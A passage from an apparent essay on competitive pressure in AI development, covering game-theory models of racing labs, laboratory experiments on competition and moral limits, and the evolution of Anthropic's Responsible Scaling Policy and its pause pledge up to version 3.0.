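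Polborn also co-authored a later model in which more competitors make the outcome worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed and raises the risk. In large enough markets, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for them, much as both firms in the two-firm game race and end up with a payoff of 3. I don't think these papers can settle merger policy, because the effect of one more competitor depends on details that nobody has measured.

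### What one company achieves by holding back

Polborn's result has an exception that matters for absolute commitments. A company that would accept no extra risk of catastrophe for any prize gains nothing by matching its rivals, so competition wouldn't wear down its limit. Polborn's example of this attitude is Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who heard that a nuclear explosion might ignite the oceans. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But in the model such a company doesn't make anyone safer by holding back, because the risk still depends on the loosest player. (Compton later agreed to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, so he too replaced his absolute limit with a number.)

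One company's restraint does more good if every developer adds some risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, danger grows with capability and speed, and shrinks as safety knowledge grows.

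When the three labs in the model race, each puts half its computing power into capability research. The period then lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

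Gan rightly concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but an 18-point cut in the chance of catastrophe would still be enormous. The exact figures deserve little confidence because the 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose to race at the assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

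The model also measures how strongly competition discourages delay. Under the common rule, the three labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, Gan's measure of total danger, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab accepts it only if the reduction is at least 8.3 points. Of that, 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership, 0.5 from each lab counting only its own share of the danger it creates, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience. A racing lab would therefore refuse a month's delay that lowered the hazard by 5 points, which is twenty times the reduction required under the common rule.

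More safety research reduces the risk, but labs use part of the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every lab's computing power lowers the risk under racing only from 75% to 54%.

A related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), models a single lab that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe at or below a fixed ceiling. When the lab reaches the ceiling, it slows down just enough to stay there and moves the spare computing power into safety research. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% monthly ceiling for each company. Even this strict-sounding limit allows a large cumulative risk over a year, about 11% for one company at the ceiling and about 30% for three. The lab in the model also has a deadline, because a rival may overtake it while it slows down.

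### When the firms meet again

So far the two firms have chosen only once. If they meet again every few months, a firm that races today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each firm restrains itself until the other races, and then races forever. Let the *discount factor*, δ, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Keeping to restraint pays 6 in every round, while a breach pays 8 once and 3 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good if

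6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.4. A firm that values the next round at least 40% as much as the present one will hold back, provided that it expects its rival to do the same.

If the payoff from racing alone is 20, restraint holds only if δ is at least 14/17, or about 0.82. This is much harder to meet because the discount factor also includes the chance that there will be a next round. If there is a 20% chance each round that one firm gains an unbeatable lead, δ cannot be higher than 0.8, and restraint fails even between perfectly patient firms. Recursive self-improvement could both raise the payoff from racing alone and make the race more likely to end each round.

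Restraint is harder still if both firms know which round will be the last. Racing in that round can't lose them any later cooperation, so they will both race. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. But the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that even a small chance that a rival always returns cooperation can make it worthwhile to protect a reputation for cooperating until near the end. Askell and colleagues thought in 2019 that the case for a definite endpoint in AI was speculative, and that companies might instead compete to stay ahead indefinitely.

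The calculation also assumes that a firm notices a breach immediately. If a breach stays secret for four rounds, the cheating firm collects 8 four times before its rival responds. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.4, so δ must be at least about 0.8 rather than 0.4.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the same problem in more detail. Two profit-maximising firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the most capable model stays within what safety research can handle. If it goes beyond that limit, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

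When the danger is low, racing regardless of safety research is an equilibrium and keeping pace with it is not. When the danger is high, the reverse is true. In between, both are equilibria, as in the two-firm game when the payoff from racing alone is 5. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing straight away. Even this loss of about 1.5% is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

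In this model, more danger leads to more restraint because both firms would lose their own profits in a disaster and know how large the danger is. Executives who underestimated the danger would behave as if they were in the low-danger case.

Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when firms can hide a new model until they deploy it. In part of the middle range, restraint survives only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. A longer delay lets a cheating firm gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with employee-like access, could shorten the delay.

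This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that more information increased the danger. But teams in their model choose only once, so the leader can learn how close its rival is, but nobody gets a chance to respond to a breach. An embedded evaluator could reveal both exactly how far ahead a company is and whether it is keeping its commitments. On these models, the second would be safer to publish than the first.

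Monitoring can also discourage a firm from stopping first. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is irreversible, and when firms can monitor each other precisely, each prefers to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. A firm may also suspect that its rival will not stop under any circumstances. With an intermediate level of trust, immediate stopping and a race to ruin are both equilibria. Such suspicion also seems to affect people's choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

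Agreements may also become harder to keep the longer they last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between countries, assumes that the follower would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years in which both sides comply, the follower would need less than six months, because computing power keeps growing while research stands still. Inspectors would then have less than half as long to discover a breach as they had at the start.

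### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe, because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own options. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would leave him worse off than walking away, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

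A firm that commits to restraint can lead its rival to choose restraint too, but only if the rival would get less from racing alone than from joint restraint. When the payoff is 5 for racing alone and 6 for joint restraint, a rival that believes the commitment will choose restraint, so an absolute commitment solves the problem. When the payoff for racing alone is 8, the rival will race, and the committed firm will get 1.

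In that case the firm would do better with a binding promise to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. The rival then gets 6 if it holds back and 3 if it races, so it holds back. This is a good argument for commitments that depend on what competitors do, but it works only if the firm can see what its rival is doing and is really bound to hold back when its rival does. With several rivals, the promise also has to specify how many must hold back, since requiring all of them to do so lets the most reckless one decide whether the firm races, as in Polborn's model.

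Most promises by companies bind them less tightly than Schelling's bet. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) describes what tends to happen to such promises. In its example, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, protecting the houses becomes the best policy, and the government gives in. People expect this, so they build. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, because the plan that was best when the government announced it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

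A promise of restraint is time-inconsistent when the payoff from racing alone is 8, because the firm wants its rival to believe the promise, but gains by racing if the rival does and holds back. When that payoff is 5, a firm whose rival has held back has no reason to break its promise.

A company's incentives also change over time. It gives up little by signing a safety framework years in advance, but much more by following it once a finished model has reached a threshold and a rival is three weeks away. A company can sincerely intend to follow the rule when it writes it and still prefer to break it later.

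Kydland and Prescott wanted institutions to make policy rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, and suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. Even a six-month notice period would outlast a rival's three-week lead. But the emergency exception would need careful drafting, because a company in a race could call almost any progress by a rival an emergency.

A penalty can also make a promise credible. Suppose a firm that races must pay a fine of *F* if an inspector catches it, which happens with probability *p*. When racing alone pays 8, a firm gains 2 by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 3 instead of 1 if the rival races. Restraint therefore becomes the better choice whatever the rival does once the expected fine, *pF*, exceeds 2. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine has to be more than 8, the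 entire payoff from racing alone. If racing alone pays 20, *pF* must exceed 14, so the fine has to be more than 56 at the same detection rate.

Reputation works as a penalty that rivals impose. In the repeated game, a firm that commits a breach gets 3 instead of 6 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.4, those losses have a present value of exactly 2, which equals the gain from the breach. Customers and employees may punish a breach too, but they have to notice it and agree that it was one. A company that rewrites its promise before acting against it makes the breach harder to notice and harder to agree on.

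### Four tests of a commitment

For *pF* to exceed the gain from racing, a promise of restraint must meet two conditions. Outsiders must be able to detect a breach, because even an enormous fine is useless if the probability of detection is zero. The penalty must also outweigh what the company gains from the breach. That gain may grow from 2 to 14 as the prize grows, so a penalty large enough for this year's AI models may be too small for the next ones.

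The commitment should also bind rivals. If only one of the two firms faces the fine, it holds back and gets 1 while the other gets 8, so it would have been better off without the commitment. If both face it, each gets 6. A company may still have good moral reasons to bind itself alone, and judging by Gan's figures, this could lower the risk considerably. But it will be under constant pressure to find a way out of the commitment.

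The fourth test is who can change the rule. A rule does not really restrain a company that can cancel its own fine or whose executives can raise the limit at will. The power to interpret the rule matters just as much, because deciding that a model falls below a threshold has the same effect as raising the threshold.

The company in the opening example might promise not to release its model until the filters work. Everyone would see the release, but few outsiders could judge whether the filters worked. The company would lose customers by waiting and might lose some goodwill by breaking the promise. Its rival has promised nothing, and the company's own managers can rewrite the promise. The promise therefore does poorly on all four tests. It would do well on all of them if an outside laboratory had to approve the filters and both companies had signed contracts with large penalties that neither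 could cancel.

A company that truly would not take the risk for any benefit might keep its promise even if it failed every test, but its rivals could not tell it apart from a company that only claimed to be unwilling.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that everyone agrees on the size of the risk. The two-firm game shows how much disagreement can matter. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce each firm's payoff by 100, and that it can happen if either firm races. Without that risk, racing alone is worth 9, mutual racing 4 and holding back alone 2. A firm that puts the risk at 1% subtracts 1 from each and gets the original payoffs of 8, 3 and 1, so it always races. A firm that puts the risk at 4% subtracts 4, leaving 5, 0 and −2. It would hold back if it were at least two-thirds confident that its rival would too.

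If these two firms compete, the cautious one races too, because it knows its rival will race and 0 is better than −2. Each firm acts sensibly given its own estimate of the risk, but the lower estimate determines the outcome for both. Better evidence about the risk could therefore do more than a fine to prevent a race, if it convinced the less worried firm that the risk was higher than it thought. The evidence could also make a race more likely by persuading the cautious firm that it had worried too much.

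The models also treat safety work mainly as a cost, but some of it improves products. An AI system that reliably follows instructions is safer and easier to sell. Suppose the safeguards added 3 to the payoff of any firm that held back. If its rival held back, a firm would get 9 from holding back and 8 from racing. If its rival raced, it would get 4 from holding back and 3 from racing. Both firms would then hold back without an agreement. Askell and colleagues point out that customers will pay for safety only if they can judge it, which is difficult with complex AI systems. Even customers who can judge it have little reason to pay extra for protection against a pandemic that would mostly kill other people. Competition is therefore more likely to produce reliable coding assistants than good protection against biological weapons.

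The two-firm game also gives each company a single set of payoffs, so it cannot represent an executive whose shares would gain from a release or a researcher who threatens to resign over one.

The payoffs also leave out nearly everyone else. Gan's common rule maximises the three labs' payoffs without counting losses to the public, so even perfect cooperation between companies could leave the risk higher than the public would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took society's losses into account. Their model has no third firm that could enter while the other two wait, and a new competitor with no reputation to lose could make an agreement between the existing firms much harder to keep.

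## What experiments show about competition and rules

Most of these models assume that firms choose whatever pays them best. Experimenters can test whether real people do the same by paying volunteers small sums to compete. Fernández Domingos and Han ran an AI race of this kind online in 2024 and 2025. They matched strangers in pairs and asked each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won £2, and tied players shared it. Players also earned between one and five pence per round, and earned more by choosing Unsafe whatever their opponent did.

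The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing the money. Losers faced no such risk, and players could lose only their own winnings, while a developer that releases a dangerous model also risks other people's lives.

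Two players who always chose Safe would earn about £1.18 each on average. With a maximum setback risk of 60%, two who always chose Unsafe would earn about 54 pence each. But a player who always chooses Safe is easy to beat. In a nine-round race, an opponent who chooses Unsafe only once finishes half a step ahead and wins the full £2, with a setback risk of under 7%.

### How players responded to their rivals

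Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Both predictions failed. In the final sample of 338 participants, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

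The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people did respond to risk, at least at the lower end. But over two-thirds of the 10% group were South African, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group, and the difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe is not statistically significant in the analyses that adjust for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

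Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. These exploratory results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because with enough comparisons, some will look impressive by chance. The clearest pattern was that players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. The table shows the size of this effect and the effect of being one step further ahead in the race, in four versions of the analysis. Positive numbers mean more Unsafe choices, and *p* is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.

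| Version of the analysis | Opponent chose Unsafe last round | One step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.863 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.106 (*p* < 0.1) |
| Effects may depend on one another | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) |
| Same, allowing for the player's first choice | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Registered in advance | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |

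If a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, a coefficient of 0.640 raises that share to about 65% after the opponent plays Unsafe. In the version of the analysis registered in advance, the share rises only to 57%, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05. That version gives each pair its own baseline, which removes some of the effect of paired players behaving alike throughout. The effect of the opponent's move is positive in every version, so it is probably real, but it could be fairly small.

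The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simple version, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The negative coefficients in the other rows apply only after both players chose Safe. After both chose Unsafe, the published coefficients from the third row add up to about +0.2, so players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. A player's position is also hard to separate from the player's inclinations, because the only way to get ahead in this game is to choose Unsafe more often than the opponent.

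Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

Testing whether competition affects moral behaviour requires a comparison group that doesn't compete. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) combined 45 online experiments that each included such a group. The researchers asked independent teams to design the experiments, picked designs at random from those submitted, and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them.

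The designs varied widely. In one, participants solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, at 10 pence per correct answer. Those in the competitive version got another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than somebody else, so they had more reason to lie. In another, some participants first competed for a £10 bonus in a dull computer task, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

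On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14). A typical competitor would rank at about the 47th percentile of people who did not compete. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small, and this one is less than half that size.

Results varied widely around the average. Seven of the 45 designs showed a harmful effect with *p* below 0.05, and two showed a beneficial one. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single design picked at random could easily have produced any result between −0.48 and +0.31. The AI race experiment is also a single design, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on it.

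In 26 of the designs, bad behaviour could help a participant win, as cutting safety work might help an AI company. The effect in these designs did not differ clearly from that in the other 19, though Huber and colleagues had limited statistical power to detect a difference. They also note that their participants competed online against strangers, and people might care more about beating someone they know.

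In an experiment by one of the 45 teams, people who lost a number-guessing game became more dishonest afterwards, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners did not change, according to an article in Medical Xpress (2023). This would fit with a fear of falling behind, and if the same holds for companies, the developer most likely to drop a limit is the one that has just lost its lead. But this was another exploratory finding that nobody had replicated when the article appeared.

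### A limit that has to hold ten times

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), which prompted much of this research, Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave participants a more serious choice between taking money and saving a real laboratory mouse from being killed. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% took €10. Other participants bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, knowing that the mouse would die if they agreed. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, the experimenters told each seller that the mouse's life was "entrusted to your care", but 72% of the sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

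Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that in the original experiment people deciding alone had chosen once, while traders had bargained ten times. They repeated the experiment with a different harm. If participants accepted a payment of up to 20 Swiss francs, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some participants decided alone and others bargained in a market. In each group, some did so once and others ten times.

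The market made no measurable difference. Among people who chose once, 41% of those deciding alone and 42% of those in the market accepted 10 francs or less. Among people who chose ten times, 69% and 75% did so at least once. Some of that increase is automatic, since ten rounds give people ten chances to accept. But based on each person's median price over the ten rounds, about 57% in both groups would still accept 10 francs or less.

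Consistency matters for absolute commitments because a developer has to keep its limit with every new model, and a single lapse may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 named the same price in every round. Among the other 57, 42% would have accepted 10 francs or less in their most scrupulous round, and 89% in their least scrupulous. Bartling and colleagues cautiously suggest that people who behave well in one round may feel entitled to behave worse in another.

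Among those who chose once, 38% of the people deciding alone and 44% of those in the market turned down every amount up to 20 francs. Only 21% and 15% did so in all ten rounds. Only one round, drawn at random, counted for payment, so accepting money in any one round had at most a one-in-ten chance of depriving a patient of the surgery. That may have made it easier to accept.

Twenty francs is also a small temptation. In one version of the mouse experiment, Falk and Szech offered up to €50, and 27.1% of participants still refused, according to a passage reproduced on the web page *Markets Tempt*. So a minority of people will keep an absolute limit when the sums are real but small, though nobody knows how many of them would have refused €50,000.

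A less harmful product can also survive competition among sellers. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao set up laboratory markets where firms could sell a cheap product that hurt a third party or a more expensive one that did not. Many Swiss participants kept trading the harmless product even when more sellers competed. But buyers showed less concern for the third party than people who made a similar choice outside a market. The harmful product was significantly more common in Chinese markets, although outside a market, Chinese and Swiss participants were equally concerned about harm.

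Bartling told the University of Zurich that in later experiments he and his colleagues asked participants to discuss the harm before trading. The fair product's share of the Chinese market then rose to nearly 50%, about its level in Switzerland without discussion. The discussions helped much less when participants were freer to skip them. These results are encouraging only for dangers that an AI company's customers can see and will pay to avoid.

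### Values people say they will not trade

The people who refused every sum may have been acting on what psychologists call a *protected value*, one that its holder refuses to trade for anything else. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca argued that such values come from rules about one's own actions rather than from a wish for the best outcome. For instance, someone with a protected value against destroying rainforest might refuse to help clear a small area even to save a larger one.

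Baron and Spranca found that people who refused to trade a value also tended to be insensitive to quantity, judging a small violation about as bad as a large one. They also tended to deny that a trade-off was necessary. Insensitivity to quantity could be useful to a developer, because it makes an executive harder to talk into a series of small exceptions. Denying the trade-off is dangerous, because a company that insists its limit requires no sacrifice will be unprepared when it does.

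Many of these values are less absolute than their holders first claim. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often gave way after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or improbable enough compared with the benefit. A rule against risking catastrophe is especially vulnerable to such exceptions because every decision about it concerns an improbable harm.

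These studies mostly asked people to judge hypothetical cases, so they could overstate or understate how firmly people hold their values. Participants lost nothing by declaring a value sacred on a questionnaire or by giving it up for an imaginary benefit. The mouse and leprosy experiments are better evidence because participants had to give up real money.

The wording of a choice matters too. Philip Tetlock calls an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money, a *taboo trade-off*. He and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. Even when the administrator saved the boy, people thought worse of him if he had taken a long time to decide. When the administrator had to choose which of two boys to save, people thought better of him if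 he took longer.

Tetlock reported in *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2003) that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. The marginal-risk argument can have this effect on a developer's decision. Accepting a risk of mass death in exchange for revenue is a taboo trade-off. The developer can describe the same release as a tragic choice to put some lives at risk because a careless rival would have endangered more. That description may be true, but it also makes the decision much easier to accept.

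Tetlock's findings also suggest that the public may punish a company for publishing a risk limit. A company that announces it will accept a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe has shown that it weighs lives against profit. A competitor that makes the same calculation in private but promises "never" looks better. Outrage at explicit numbers could therefore push companies towards vaguer promises, which are easier to escape.

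### Experts playing companies and states

Some researchers try to get closer to real decisions by having experts play the companies and governments in an AI race. The best known exercise is Intelligence Rising, in which teams set strategy over several simulated years while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games over four years. In these games, races between teams were destabilising, and cooperation between states was important for avoiding catastrophe. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

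This is weak evidence about what companies would do. The account relies on the facilitators' experience, and no comparison group played without a race. The designers also decided how dangerous fast development would be, so racing will tend to end badly if they made it dangerous. Players risk nothing, may enjoy playing a ruthless executive, and have little reason to protect a reputation because they know the game will end within hours.

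Such exercises are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. If a team playing a company finds a way around an agreement in an afternoon, a real company with lawyers could find it too. This holds even if the players aren't typical and the game isn't realistic in every respect.

### From volunteers to companies

Experiments on individuals probably overstate how well a company would keep a limit that its owners disliked, because they leave out the ways that competition removes people and companies that hold back. A volunteer who always chooses Safe gives up at most a few pounds and stays in the experiment, but a chief executive who holds back a model may give up billions of dollars in sales, and the board can replace her with somebody who will release it. Investors can also move their money to a company with fewer scruples.

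Other differences favour companies. They can sign contracts, pay outside inspectors and require several people to approve a release, whereas the players in the AI race had no way to bind themselves. Some employees might also resign if their company broke a promise. But each player saw the opponent's moves as soon as the round ended, while a developer often can't tell whether a rival has shortened its safety tests, and may assume the worst.

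The percentages in these experiments are therefore almost no guide to how companies behave. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, but a different prize or penalty would have produced a different number. Differences between conditions are more likely to apply to companies, especially when many experiments have found them. People's tendency to copy an opponent's last move is a good candidate, because researchers have found it in many other repeated games based on the prisoner's dilemma. If executives behave similarly, one developer's visible breach of its limits would make it harder for the others to defend theirs.

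Fernández Domingos and Han propose testing commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns in future versions of their race. Those versions would be more informative if some participants played without a rival, if Unsafe choices could hurt people outside the pair, and if players answered to investors who could replace them. Even with these changes, a laboratory experiment could not reproduce stakes of billions of dollars.

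## How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It kept the main wording of that promise through three revisions of its policy, then dropped it on 24 February 2026. Every version of the policy is public.

### The promise of September 2023

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic (2023) placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for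 early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Each level required security measures before Anthropic trained a model at that level and further safeguards before it released one. The policy promised, in bold type, that Anthropic would "pause the scaling" or delay the release if it could build a model but could not yet meet these requirements. "Scaling" meant any broad increase in a model's capabilities, so the promise covered training as well as release.

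Anthropic also rejected the marginal-risk argument, which holds that a dangerous model is acceptable if rivals' models already pose the same danger. The safety levels measured how much danger a model added to existing danger, so a model's level could fall if, for instance, defences against biological attacks improved. But Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' language models should not count towards that existing danger. If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

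The pledge had one exception for rivals. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic might have loosened its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help with the defence, so a competitor with a good product and mediocre safety tests would not have qualified.

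Anthropic could also change the policy itself. In version 1.0, it said it expected to update the policy periodically, including by correcting the existing levels, and it put off defining ASL-4 until it was ready to train ASL-3 models. The promise was strict about when Anthropic had to pause, but Anthropic would decide the strictest requirements itself and could rewrite the others.

### What versions 2.0 to 2.2 kept

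Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024, version 2.1 in March 2025 and version 2.2 in May 2025. Anthropic opened all three by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Readers could not tell from that opening sentence that the promise had changed.

The exception for rivals had changed a great deal. The new clause, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, applied if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". It would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including that from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

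This was the marginal-risk argument that the 2023 footnote had rejected. Anthropic could now relax its pledge if a competitor had a dangerous model and weaker safeguards. Previously, the exception had applied only if a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The changelog for version 2.0 doesn't list this among its eleven notable changes. The February 2026 revision drew the headlines, but 16 months earlier Anthropic had already given up the principle that rivals' conduct was no excuse for relaxing its own.

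Other changes made the policy easier to comply with. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that in 2024 it finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the resulting risk minimal and extended the interval between tests to six months so that teams would not have to rush. Version 2.1 dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. Version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, in the same month that Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections. Each change had a defensible reason, but thezvi is right that some requirements changed when they became inconvenient.

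The pledge still affected what Anthropic did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to invent policies of this kind and later joined the company, credits the RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments had to cooperate on the filters meant to prevent this, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and refuse some requests for exemptions. Karnofsky thinks that without a public deadline, only some teams would have given this work priority. He had worked on the policy himself, so he is not a neutral judge, but his account is specific and plausible. The threat of a pause seems to have worked as a deadline, though there is no public sign that it ever caused a pause.

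### What version 3.0 put in its place

Until February 2026, Anthropic tried to set out in the RSP both what would keep catastrophic risk low and what the company itself would do. Version 3.0 separated the two. One column of its main table lists Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. Another lists Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which are not promises.

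The industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ greatly for models that could help a well-funded team of experts create a weapon far deadlier than Covid-19. The industry recommendation calls for a strong argument that the model will not make such teams significantly more likely to succeed, which would probably require security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves from stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and to send policymakers ideas for detecting and responding to such attacks. Version 3.0 removed the promise to build stronger protections before going further, though Williams and Freund point out that it did not weaken any already in place.

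To keep pressure on itself, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. The company calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" but not hard commitments. It will report whether it has met them and will try not to lower a goal merely because it has missed it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These achievements are modest, since launching a project is much easier than completing one, but Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones.

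Anthropic publishes a second new document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. The report covers the models on sale and any internal models that pose significant additional risks, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, it must say so even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Williams and Freund welcome the reports because no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, but they object that Anthropic would be evaluating itself. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model, defined by its effect on the speed of research, and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk.

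Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report and decide whether to proceed. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in that decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a say in who sits on the Board, must both explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on the argument, the report must also compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

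This approval rule is a real improvement on letting two executives decide alone that rivals' behaviour excuses Anthropic's. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so would have considerable influence over whether the argument is judged to have played a "major" role. The rule is also easier to remove than to satisfy, because the policy lets the Board approve changes after only consulting the Trust. The trustees could refuse to approve a report that relied on the marginal-risk argument, but they could not stop the Board from removing the need for their approval.

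### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to version 3.0 describes three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do. Anthropic's promise to delay for safety while it has a significant lead applies only if it has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

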